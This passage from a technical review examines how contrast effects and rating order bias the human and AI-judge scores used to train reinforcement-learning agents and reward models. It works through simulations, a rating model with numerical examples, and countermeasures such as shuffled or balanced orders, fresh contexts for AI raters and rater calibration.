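Ramesh and colleagues describe some feedback patterns as cognitive bias, while MacGlashan and colleagues treat the same patterns as good teaching. Which description fits depends largely on how the developer uses the score.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used live scores from 50 people who had guided agents in three games. They suspected that people reward exploration early in training and penalise it later, once they expect the agent to head for the goal. With COACH, this shift could be useful feedback. But Ji and Chen wanted a reward model that would keep training the agent after the people had left, so they treated the shift as an inconsistency and removed it by comparing only scores given within the same five seconds.

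Their evidence for a moving standard is limited. They found that near-identical moments at different times often got very different scores, but careless scoring would also produce this. They did not show that the later scores were usually lower.

The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that any signal measured against the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. It leaves open whether treating such signals as rewards makes other learning methods unstable. The examples above suggest the danger is greatest when a program stores scores and reuses them after the policy has changed.

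Developers therefore have to decide what a score means before they collect any. They can ask "How good was that?" to measure absolute quality, or "Was that better than usual?" to measure improvement. If they ask a vague question such as "How did it do?", each rater will choose an interpretation, and the data will mix the two. Raters may still struggle to follow a clear question, which is a separate problem that rater training tries to address.

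Scores should measure absolute quality when they train a lasting reward model or help a developer choose between versions of an agent. Scores that measure improvement suit live training in which the program uses each score once to update the current policy and then discards the score.

When it is unclear how the ratings will be used, it is safer to have raters score absolute quality. A program can turn absolute scores into improvement scores by subtracting the agent's recent average, but it can't recover absolute quality from improvement scores unless it knows what baseline each rater had in mind.

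## How much does contrast in the ratings harm the trained agent?

Nobody appears to have compared agents trained on human scores with and without a contrast effect. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Ramesh and colleagues, who trained Atari agents on deliberately distorted game scores and reported that performance fell by up to 98%. That figure is a poor guide to the harm from human raters because the simulated distortion was quite different from the contrast effect in the researchers' rating trials.

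### The simulated trainers

Ramesh and colleagues multiplied the points that an agent scored by a factor L between 0 and 1:

reward = L × points scored

L started at 1 and fell as the agent's best score so far rose, to imitate a trainer who becomes harder to please after seeing good play. In some conditions L fell linearly, and in others exponentially. The simulated trainer updated L once, halfway through training, or every two million steps, or whenever the agent set a new record. Each agent trained for ten million steps. The table shows the average true score over the last million:

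| When L changed | How L fell | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (undistorted) | – | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, halfway | Linearly | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once, halfway | Exponentially | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps | Linearly | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps | Exponentially | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
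| Every new record | Linearly | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every new record | Exponentially | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The "up to 98%" figure comes from Breakout, where the score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 in the worst condition (a drop of almost 99%) and to 0.4 in two others.

All 12 exponential results were worse than the undistorted ones, but seven of the 12 linear results were better. A single linear cut halfway through training improved the score in every game and doubled it in Beam Rider. Ramesh and colleagues concluded that agents learn worse when the trainer's standard changes more often or more steeply. The table supports this only loosely. A single exponential change ruined the Breakout score, and when L changed with every record, the linear version gave worse results than the exponential one in Pong and Space Invaders.

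The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* explains that smaller rewards need not hurt an agent, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The size of the rewards does affect how far each update moves the policy, so cutting them halfway through training may have improved the agent's scores by making later updates smaller and steadier. The improvements could also be luck, since training runs with identical settings can end with very different scores, and the paper that reports the improvements doesn't give the number of runs behind each score.

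An exponential fall in L can leave the agent with almost no reward for breaking a brick. If L fell by 10% for each point of the best score (an invented rate), it would be about 0.005 after a best score of 50. Frequent changes in L cause another problem, because these agents had a critic, which must relearn how much reward to expect after each change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* calls this a moving target, and points out that a proof about which policy is best doesn't show how well an agent learns while its rewards keep changing.

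### How the simulation differs from contrast

People in the rating trials overrated a mediocre agent after watching a bad one, but the simulated trainers never overrated an agent because L could not rise above 1.

Contrast also depends on what the rater has just seen, so a terrible game should make the next one look better. But L depended on the best score the agent had ever achieved, so after one lucky game L stayed low, however badly the agent played afterwards.

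Multiplying a reward is also different from shifting it. If the agent makes an excellent move and then a useless one worth 0, multiplying by L leaves the second score at 0, whereas a contrast effect would push it below zero. Pong is more complicated because the agent can also lose points. Ramesh and colleagues wanted the penalties to grow as the agent improved, but a falling L would shrink them, and the paper doesn't give the formula they used instead.

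The simulations are closer to the gradual decline in trainers' feedback that *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports. Ramesh and colleagues also did not fit L to their participants' ratings, so the size of the distortion would have been arbitrary even if the formula had been realistic.

The simulations may have been too mild in one respect, because they left out overrating. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) trained a language model with controlled errors in its rewards. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did much more harm than failing to reward right ones. Errors that depended on the model's own policy also did more harm than independent errors. Contrast in live feedback also depends on the agent's behaviour, but the comparison is loose because it depends on earlier behaviour rather than on the action the rater is scoring.

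### When contrast cancels out

The rating model introduced at the start gives a very different prediction from the simulations. The derivation below is an original illustration, not a published result.

Let r_t be the true reward for step t, and suppose the rater scores each step as

r_t − c·r_{t−1}

This is the earlier model with severity, noise and the usual level all set to zero. The first step has no earlier reward, so its score is r_0. The agent maximises total discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Over an episode whose last step is T, the true total is

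G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^T·r_T

Each reward except the last affects the total of the ratings twice. It counts in full at its own step, and then lowers the next rating by c times its value. That deduction comes one step later, so it counts γ times as much. The net weight on each of these rewards is therefore 1 − cγ times its usual weight. The last reward keeps its full weight because no rating follows it. The total of the ratings is

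(1 − cγ)·G + cγ^(T+1)·r_T

For example, if three steps are worth 4, 8 and 6, with c = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the ratings are 4, 6.8 and 3.6. The true total is 16.06, and the ratings total 13.04. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.73 × 16.06 is 11.72 and the last-step term adds 1.31.

In a long episode the last-step term is close to zero, because γ^(T+1) is about 0.00004 with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps. The total of the ratings is then a scaled-down version of the true total, so the policy with the highest true total still gets the highest total rating. An agent can't gain by playing badly to make its next move look good, because with γ = 0.9 it loses one point now to gain 0.27 of a point on the next step.

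Contrast slows learning because it shrinks the rating differences between policies by 27%, while the random noise in the ratings stays the same size. If that noise is the main obstacle, the agent needs nearly twice as many ratings to tell two policies apart (1/0.73² is about 1.9).

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about random errors in the automatic checkers that reward language models for right answers. As long as the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones, the errors slow training but don't change its final result. When the gap between the two approval rates is 50 percentage points, training takes about twice as long as with a perfect checker.

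The cancellation is a case of potential-based reward shaping, a well-studied way of guiding an agent by adding a term to its reward. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. If the potential is c times the previous reward, the biased rating equals (1 − cγ)·r_t plus such a term, so the bias in effect shrinks the reward and adds a term that does not change the best policy.

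This argument assumes that the rater compares each step with the agent's previous step in the same episode. The Atari participants scored whole games, and compared each game with a different one. Suppose an agent trains on one score per game, and the quality of the previous game shifts that score. The shift doesn't depend on what the agent does in the current game. It therefore adds noise without changing the average update, like a harsh trainer's deductions in COACH. This holds for methods that use each score once to update the current policy, as long as the agent's choices in one game don't depend on how the previous game went.

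### When the cancellation fails

The last-step term can matter in a short episode. Suppose one route has two steps worth 6 then 5, and another has two worth 2 then 8. The first is better, with a total of 11 against 10. With c = 0.3 and no discounting, the ratings total 9.2 for the first route and 9.4 for the second, so the agent would learn the worse one. The second route gains because its best step comes last, so no later rating is lowered by comparison with it. Reward shaping has the same weakness. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the hint added by the step before, but no step follows the final state, so the potential there must be zero.

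**Episodes of different lengths.** The full rating model subtracts c(r_{t−1} − m), where m is the rater's usual level. This adds a constant, cm, to the rating of every step after the first, so the total for a longer episode includes the constant more times.

Suppose each step costs a robot 1 point and finishing the task earns 10, so the last step is worth 9. A four-step route has a true total of 6, and a ten-step route has a total of 0. Suppose also that the rater expects 5 points per step and c is 0.3. After a step worth −1, the next rating is 1.8 points too high, so an ordinary step is rated 0.8 instead of −1. Without discounting, the ratings total 11.4 for the short route and 16.2 for the long one, so the robot would learn to take the long route.

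Agents respond to offsets in this way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents that earned reward for resembling an expert. When every reward was positive, the agents failed in every environment and kept going until time ran out. When every reward was negative, they did well if finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. If there were other ways to end it, they tended to do so early without succeeding. The rewards came from a program, not biased raters, but adding a large enough constant to human scores would create the same incentives.

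TAMER ignores later rewards and chooses each action only by its predicted score. Shah and colleagues point out that this produces a bad policy when the scores are ordinary rewards. It also prevents the cancellation, because TAMER never counts the lower rating that a good action causes on the next step.

Suppose that early in training the agent makes a move of quality 5 in some situation, usually after moves of quality 1. Later it makes a move of quality 6 in the same situation, usually after moves of quality 9. With c = 0.3 and m = 5, the worse move gets an average rating of 6.2 and the better one 4.8, so TAMER would choose the worse move. If both moves followed good and bad ones equally often, their ratings would shift by the same amount and TAMER would choose correctly.

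**Value estimates that leave out the previous reward.** Many training methods estimate the future reward from each situation and use that estimate in place of the rewards that actually follow. A biased rating depends on the previous reward, so an accurate estimate must account for that reward. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) shows that when an agent remembers too little to tell different histories apart, its estimate becomes an average over them, weighted by how likely each one is.

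Suppose an agent can move to X or Y, and both moves have quality 5. It then makes one last move, which has quality 7 from X and 6 from Y, so X is the right choice. But most visits to X come from elsewhere, after moves of quality 9, and most visits to Y come after moves of quality 1. With c = 0.3 and m = 5, the average rating for the last move is about 5.8 from X and 7.2 from Y. An agent that relied on those averages would go to Y. If its estimates also depended on the quality of the previous move, it would expect 7 from X and 6 from Y, and go to X.

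### From ratings to a reward model

A reward model learns roughly the average rating for each kind of behaviour. Under the rating model, contrast lowers that average by c times how much better the preceding items were than m. Later ratings in the same episode can't cancel this error, because the reward model learns from separate clips or texts.

If every kind of behaviour follows items of the same average quality, contrast shifts all the average ratings equally. Otherwise it can change their order. Suppose cautious driving has quality 6 and reckless driving 5, but the cautious clips usually follow clips of quality 8 and the reckless ones follow clips of quality 4. With c = 0.3 and m = 5, cautious driving has an average rating of 5.1 and reckless driving 5.3. The reward model would then favour reckless driving. Similarly, if raters see clips from an improving agent in training order, late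 clips follow better clips than early ones do, which tends to shrink the difference between their ratings.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that adding the same amount to every rating does no harm in tasks with a single step, such as choosing one reply to a prompt. A bias that differs between actions can make a worse action look best, and then more data won't reveal the right choice. Ji and colleagues consider such reversals unrealistic and assume in their analysis that raters put actions in the right order on average. The driving example would violate that assumption, even though each rater's bias is modest.

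Once a bias is in the reward model, running more training episodes doesn't remove it. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved this for REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high total reward follows them. Independent errors that average zero make the updates noisier but leave their average direction correct, and averaging over more episodes reduces the noise. With a systematic bias, the average update is

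correct update + ∇B

Here B is the expected total discounted bias under the agent's current policy, and ∇B is the direction of change that increases B fastest. If B is the same for every policy, ∇B is zero and the bias does no harm. If B is higher for reckless driving, training pushes the agent towards recklessness, and averaging over more episodes doesn't prevent this.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative numbers, not measurements, to trace how their hypothesised bias from strained raters could pass into a language model. Suppose 20% of choices come from raters in an altered state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick replies of a certain kind. If those replies would otherwise win half the time, they win 53% of the time. A reward model that fits the choices exactly gives those replies an advantage of about 0.12 points.

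Training can make that small advantage much larger. If λ is the strength of the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy, then in the ideal case an advantage of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(Δr/λ). With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. If the starting model was equally likely to give either of two replies, the trained model would give the favoured one rather than the other about 77% of the time.

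Averaging doesn't remove a persistent bias like this, even if the raters are independent. If their errors are correlated, averaging also reduces noise less. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among the people who rate language models.

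Contrast could produce both problems. If all raters see the items in the same order, they will make similar errors on the same items. If one kind of reply often comes after strong items, raters will consistently underrate it. These numbers don't apply directly to contrast, though, because a shift that affects both replies in a pair equally would cancel out.

Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. Developers often check a reward model by comparing its predictions with human judgements left out of its training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same conditions affected both sets of judgements, a biased model will agree with the biased test data. For contrast effects, this risk is greatest when raters see the test items in the same kind of order as the training items.

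Evidence from real ratings is somewhat reassuring. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, agents trained on people's ratings of recorded clips did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, although people often gave different scores to clips with similar true rewards. Any contrast in those ratings did not stop the agents from learning. But the researchers did not measure contrast, so the effect may have been small in their data, or their method may have tolerated it.

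## Does changing the order in which raters see behaviour remove the bias?

Shuffling recorded clips stops contrast from consistently favouring one kind of behaviour. The previous clip still shifts each score, but the shift is random, so it averages out over raters who see the clips in different orders. A designer can't shuffle live feedback, because what the agent does next depends on the scores it has just received.

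### What random order does to the scores

Suppose each clip from an agent's training is one point better than the last, and a rater scores the clips in that order. In the rating model, each score rises by 1 because the clip is better, but falls by c because the clip before it was better too. After the first clip, scores rise by only 1 − c per clip. With c = 0.3, a real improvement of ten points raises the scores by only seven.

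In random order, a clip's quality is almost unrelated to that of the clip before it. Contrast therefore shifts the scores of good and bad clips by about the same amount on average, and an extra point of quality again adds about one point to the expected score. The exact figure for n clips is 1 + c/n. It is slightly above one because a clip can't follow itself, so the best clip follows slightly worse clips, on average, than the worst clip does. For 20 clips and c = 0.3, the figure is 1.015.

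The remaining effect is noise. The previous clip shifts a score by −c(q_{t−1} − m), and the variance of that shift is

c² × Var(q)

If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, its variance is 4, and the noise has a variance of 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Even in a random order, contrast effects can matter when only one person rates the clips. If quality follows a bell curve and there is no other noise, the worse of two clips one point apart gets the higher score about 12% of the time. With ten raters who each see a different order, the worse clip gets the higher average score only about 0.01% of the time. If all ten see the same random order, the figure is still 12%.

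Shuffling doesn't always help with a single rater. If an agent improves at a perfectly steady rate, showing its clips in training order shrinks the gaps between scores by 30% but adds no noise. The clips are then easier to tell apart in training order than in random order if the rater's other noise has a standard deviation below about 0.6. But real agents improve unevenly. Training order also mixes up the agent's progress with the rater's drift, because a rater who grows stricter during the session makes the agent seem to learn more slowly. Shuffling also turns most of that drift into noise.

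### A separate order for each rater

Shuffling is already common. For example, in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items in shuffled order to reduce anchoring and fatigue. But many crowdsourcing projects shuffle a set of items once and then show every rater the same order.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that showing every rater the same order leaves errors in the averages. In one dataset, at least 15 people scored each of a set of machine translations, all in the same order. A single rater's scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher for translations that came after a good one than for those that came after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 raters reduced the gap only to 0.12. This is assimilation, but a shared order would preserve contrast in the same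 way. In two yes/no tasks, raters were biased against repeating their previous answer. That could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end.

Some of the 0.12 gap could reflect a real difference in quality, because translations that happened to follow good ones may have been slightly better. Because the workers shared a single order, the data can't separate this explanation from bias, although the gap was larger than chance would usually produce. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order. They base this on statistical reasoning and did not test it in a new experiment.

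They expected the bias to have little effect on the average scores of whole translation systems, since each system's output was scattered through the sequence. Scores for individual translations were still vulnerable, so they warned against training automatic metrics on those scores. A reward model that learns from many similar clips has some protection because the errors in their ratings partly cancel, but it has much less if each kind of behaviour appears in only a few clips.

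Sometimes raters can see behaviour in only one order. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) gives the example of a figure skating competition. A random draw is fair on average over many competitions, but that doesn't help the skater who follows the champion today. Judges could revise earlier scores as they see more skaters, but they would have to remember every performance, and a biased judge could go back and mark down a favourite's rivals. With recorded clips, raters can at least watch the earlier ones again.

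### Balanced sequences

A random order balances the clips only on average. A Williams design balances them exactly: each item appears equally often in each position, and comes immediately after every other item equally often. For four clips, four sequences are enough:

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
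| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each clip comes first once and follows each of the other three once. Suppose clips A, B, C and D have true qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, with c = 0.3 and m = 5. The average scores are then about 1.8, 3.9, 6.1 and 8.2, which are evenly spaced and close to the true values. If all four raters watched the clips in the order A, B, C, D, the averages would be 2, 4.9, 6.3 and 7.7.

Fully balancing the order of clips requires at least as many sequences as clips, which is impractical for several hundred clips. A designer could instead balance groups, such as clips from early, middle and late training, so that each group follows every other group equally often. This works only as well as the groups predict quality, and training stage is a less reliable predictor when agents get worse during training, as they sometimes do.

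A balanced order, such as a Williams design, is probably only slightly better than separate random orders. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) simulated AI raters choosing the best of six items, using statistical models fitted to the behaviour of real AI raters. For a rater that treated the first item differently from the rest, a Williams design raised the chance of picking the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points. For a rater whose verdicts varied little with position, the design made no detectable difference. The advantage shrinks as the set grows, because the first position becomes a smaller part of the sequence. A balanced order is still worth using for a small set with few raters, since it takes no extra rating time.

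### Neutral items and breaks

Another approach is to show the same middling clip before every target. In the rating model, contrast then shifts every target's score by the same amount, which preserves the differences between scores without adding noise. However, raters spend half their time on the middling clip and may soon stop paying attention to it. The previous target may also still influence the score, since in online reviews the effect from two places back was about half as strong as the effect from one place back.

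There is little evidence that spacing helps. Mathur and colleagues found no significant order effect among the more reliable raters when they scored headlines for several emotions. Raters gave six other scores between two scores for the same emotion, which may have weakened any order effect. The dataset may also have been too small to reveal one.

Putting unrelated items between the targets could also increase the bias. In Huang and colleagues' face-rating study, the ringtones removed the contrast effect but not the opposing pull towards the previous rating. Because these two effects partly cancel each other, removing only the contrast could leave a larger net bias. Using the same neutral clip each time would reduce this risk, provided that raters scored it consistently.

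Nobody appears to have tested whether breaks reduce contrast in ratings of AI agents. A break might let the memory of the last clip fade, but it might also make the rater less sure of what is normal. In the translation data, the pull towards the previous score was about three times as strong in the first third of a session as in the last third, at least among the most reliable workers. If that was because people were still learning to use the scale, they might have to relearn it after a long break.

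### Which clips a rater sees

Shuffling changes the order of the clips but not which clips are in the set, and according to range-frequency theory, each clip's score also depends on the other clips in the set. If one rater scores clips from early training and another scores clips from late training, shuffling each set separately won't make their scores comparable, so each rater needs a mixture of clips from all stages.

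Mixing is harder when the agent is learning from the scores. Researchers could alternate its new episodes with old clips chosen at random. Contrast would still add noise to the scores, but the noise wouldn't track the agent's recent progress. However, the old clips would take up half the rater's time, and this method can't work if the rater is scoring single actions a few seconds apart. It would also interfere with methods such as COACH, which can use comparisons with the agent's recent behaviour.

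A second possibility is to record a batch of episodes, shuffle them, collect the scores and only then update the policy. The agent has to wait for the scores, and the shuffling works only within each batch. Adding a few old clips to each batch would show whether raters' standards were rising as the agent improved. No experiment on contrast appears to have tested either approach.

### Separating drift from real differences

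*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the phrase "rather than" had become more annoying in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase in two batches, without knowing which papers the sentences came from. Each saw the sentences in a separate random order. In each batch, 40 sentences from early in the sequence appeared again later, hidden among new ones.

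The first annotator found 1.6% of uses from 2019 annoying and 11.5% from 2026. The second found none from 2019 annoying and 8.3% from 2026. On repeated sentences, the first annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the second 84%, and few labels changed to or from "annoying". This makes it unlikely that the annotators became more irritable as they worked through a batch.

The annotators' standards may still have changed between sessions. The first annotator found 17.9% of the 2026 uses in a later set annoying, and reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that this drift affects comparisons between groups less than it affects absolute rates, because random order spreads each group across the whole session. Random order does help in this way, but an annotator who becomes more sensitive may react more strongly to the 2026 sentences while still finding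 the 2019 ones harmless. Drift could then widen the gap between the groups, although the gap was already large in the earlier batches.

Hidden repeats alone can't identify contrast. The second time a sentence appeared, it followed a different sentence, so a changed label could come from contrast, drift or a slip. If far more labels move from "legitimate" to "annoying" than the other way, the rater's standard has probably drifted. To detect contrast, some repeats would have to follow the same item as they did the first time, and others a better or worse one.

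### AI raters can start afresh

An AI rater can judge each item in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains only the instructions and that item. Developers often put many items in one conversation because it is cheaper and lets the model judge each item relative to the others.

Li and Ding tested such a shared conversation by having three models each accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 different random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Part of this gap, at most about 3.4 points, would arise without any bias because each proposal appears only once per conversation, so accepting a good one leaves slightly weaker ones to come. But Li and Ding still found contrast in all three AI raters when they used a statistical model that accounted for each proposal's quality. The effect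 could be large; in the version fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, one acceptance would cut the next proposal's chance of acceptance from 60% to about 34%.

They also found a problem that random order doesn't solve. Suppose a model accepts a middling proposal 38% of the time. Two others, one better and one worse by the same amount on the statistical model's quality scale, might have acceptance rates of 68% and 15%, which average about 41%. A group of mixed quality can therefore look better than a uniform group with the same average quality. In simulations with two equally good groups, comparing average acceptance rates favoured the more varied group 83% of the time with 30 random orders and 98% with 150, so more data made the mistake more likely. This is a problem only when comparing average quality, because the acceptance rates really do differ.

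*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) compared shared conversations with fresh contexts. Twelve models answered yes/no questions, such as whether code was ready to use or an online comment was appropriate. They judged each item alone and after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, because models sometimes gave different answers to the same question even in a fresh context.

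Temkit's formula and examples imply that most of the models showed both a contrast effect and a general shift towards "yes", although the paper describes them as following their earlier answers. By the formula, any history of judgements made "yes" more likely, by about 11 percentage points after mostly "no" answers, 10 after an even mix and 5 after mostly "yes" answers. GPT-4.1 Nano, for instance, rejected five borderline comments every time when it saw them alone, and approved them every time after a run of mostly "no" answers. The 6-point difference between the mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories is the contrast effect, and it is similar in size to the gap for Gemini. The general shift towards "yes" is a separate effect of having judged other items at all.

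Five one-sided answers in a 50-answer history had the same effect whether they came at the start, came at the end or were scattered throughout. This reveals little about whether spacing helps, because the other 45 answers were an even mix, and an even mix alone caused a shift of about the same size. Replacing all the earlier judgements with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, reduced the shift. It became too small to distinguish from chance in GPT-4.1 Nano and fell by more than half in Llama 3.2 3B.

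An earlier score can also affect an AI rater. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores dropped the most, by 0.71 points, and GPT-4.1's dropped by 0.41.

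This looks like assimilation, because the scores moved towards the low number. But all the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a high one would have raised the new score. The prompt also included an attempt number, which may have contributed.

Telling the model to ignore the information had mixed results. When GPT-4.1 scored one summary, a warning left the drop about the same (0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without it), and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it to 0.63. In a separate test on 219 messages that people had already classified, GPT-4.1 classified 76% correctly in a fresh context and 68% when it saw an incorrect earlier label. With a warning, it classified 74% correctly in both cases.

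A fresh context removes the influence of earlier items and scores because the model can't see them. The verdict can still be wrong, as the 76% shows, and the model may still be too strict or too lenient. Kapetanovic and colleagues and Temkit both used the fresh context as their baseline, so most of their results show how far history moves a judgement, not which judgement is better. All these experiments also used models older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the strongest models may be more or less susceptible.

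Raters can judge each criterion separately, as well as each item. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that a model was less accurate in seven of eight settings when it judged several criteria in one call than when it judged each one separately.

The drawback of judging each item in a fresh context is that the model has to process the instructions again every time. Temkit tested an alternative that takes less processing, mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no" in one conversation. This stopped the verdicts from drifting as the conversation went on, but they still differed overall from those in a fresh context. If a developer can use fresh contexts for only some items, the best candidates are those the model is unsure about, because the conversation history shifted verdicts on them more than twice as much as verdicts on clear-cut items.

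## Do rater training and fixed reference examples help?

Rater training and fixed reference examples are meant to make raters less affected by the previous clip, whereas shuffling changes which clip that is. Developers can use some of these methods with live feedback, where shuffling is impossible. The methods can make raters more consistent with one another, but there is little evidence that they reduce contrast effects. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do so in ratings of AI agents, so the predictions below come from the rating model.

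### What each measure should change

In that model, making a strict rater more generous changes the rater's severity, a, but the previous clip affects the rating less only if the contrast coefficient, c, is lower.

| Measure | Severity differences | Drift | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions of scale points | Smaller | Smaller if raters reread them | Smaller only if the descriptions are concrete |
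| Practice on clips of every quality level | Smaller | Little lasting effect | Perhaps smaller |
| Calibration items with feedback during the work | Smaller | Smaller | Unchanged, and easy to mistake for severity |
| Reference clip kept on screen | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller if raters keep comparing clips with it |

A written description of a rating should tie the number to something the rater can see without comparing clips, such as "returns about half of the balls". "Average" is a poor description because the rater has to choose what to compare the clip with, and the previous clip is the easiest choice. A rater who applied concrete descriptions perfectly would have a c of zero. But a program could probably count the balls too, and qualities that need a human judge, such as politeness, are hard to describe so concretely. Countable evidence may not be enough either, because the contrast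 effect was still large in the Pong trial with a visible game score, although nobody had told those raters which scores deserved which rating.

Practice gives raters more clips to compare with, so each one affects a rating less. Suppose a rater judges by range-frequency theory with equal weights, and has four other clips in mind besides the one being rated. Replacing a worse clip among those four with a better one, without changing the range, lowers the rating by 1.25 points on a ten-point scale. With 20 other clips in mind, the rating falls by only 0.25 points. This benefit depends on the rater remembering the practice clips as well as the latest one, which becomes less likely as a session goes on. The practice clips also need to cover the quality range evenly, because ordinary play looks good after a run of bad examples.

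Practice can also bring raters' scores closer together without reducing contrast. With c = 0.3, two raters whose usual levels are 3 and 7 give scores that differ by 1.2 points on every clip after the first. If practice gives them the same usual level, that difference disappears even though c is still 0.3.

A calibration item is an item of known or agreed quality that the designer mixes in with the real ones. The rater scores it and then learns the agreed score. This works well against drift, because a rater who has grown stricter finds out. But suppose an item of quality 5 comes right after a clip of quality 9. A rater with c = 0.3 gives it 3.8, learns that the right score was 5, and decides to add 1.2 points to every score, which makes the rater too generous without removing the contrast effect.

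Designers can avoid this by placing calibration items after clips of average quality. They can also place the items after good and bad clips equally often and use the ratings to estimate c. This rater gives the item 3.8 after a 9 and 6.2 after a 1. Dividing the 2.4-point gap by the 8 points between the preceding clips gives an estimate of 0.3 for c.

A reference clip on screen lets the rater compare every clip with the same standard. Suppose the reference has quality r, and a share k of the comparison moves to it from the previous clip. The score becomes

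y_t = a + q_t − c[(1 − k)q_{t−1} + k·r − m] + e_t

The reference shifts every score by the same amount, and the previous clip's effect shrinks from c to c(1 − k). With c = 0.3 and k = 0.5, the gap between a clip's score after a 9 and its score after a 1 falls from 2.4 points to 1.2. This extension of the model is only an illustration, and k is unknown. A rater who watches the reference once and then ignores it has a k near zero. Someone scoring single actions a few seconds apart has no time to look at the reference.

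### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Training can increase agreement between raters without reducing contrast, so higher agreement doesn't show that training has worked. Suppose two raters with c = 0.3 see a clip of quality 5 after a clip of quality 9, and one is a point stricter than the other. They score it 3.8 and 2.8. After training, both score it 3.8. Their scores now match, but contrast has made both 1.2 points too low. If each rater had seen the clips in a different order, the contrast would have shown up as disagreement between their scores.

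In one translation study, agreement among annotators may have been misleading. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) describes a comparison by Castilho in which annotators agreed most when they scored single sentences in random order and least when they scored whole documents. Castilho suggested that annotators may be more forgiving of errors and ambiguities when they can't see the surrounding text.

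Knowles and Lo also analysed calibration sets from a 2022 translation evaluation, in which several annotators scored the same sentences from 0 to 100. The annotators used the scale very differently. In separate quality-control data, people tended to give an unchanged sentence a slightly lower score after seeing damaged translations of other sentences in the same document, whereas a contrast effect would raise its score. This may not be a bias, since a good sentence can fit badly into a damaged document. But it means a calibration item can get a different score when its surroundings change.

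*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) shows how a calibration set can correct for differences in evaluators' severity. Evaluators still varied widely after instruction and training, so the researchers had them all score the same set of English sentence pairs, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. If the consensus average for the set was 3.0 and an evaluator's average was 3.2, the researchers deducted 0.2 from all of that evaluator's scores. This can't remove contrast effects, because the deduction is the same whatever came before an item.

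Raters can also still differ in severity after preparation. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, had three people rate 209 recordings of customer-support conversations from 1 to 5. The raters could see descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5 and held a calibration meeting before the main work. Their average scores for audio clarity still ranged from 3.66 to 4.78. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the preparation had narrowed a larger gap.

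### Teaching raters what to judge

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that developers can change how people judge agents. It tested whether on-screen information, training or a reworded question could make people follow a particular rule when choosing between two clips, but it did not measure contrast effects.

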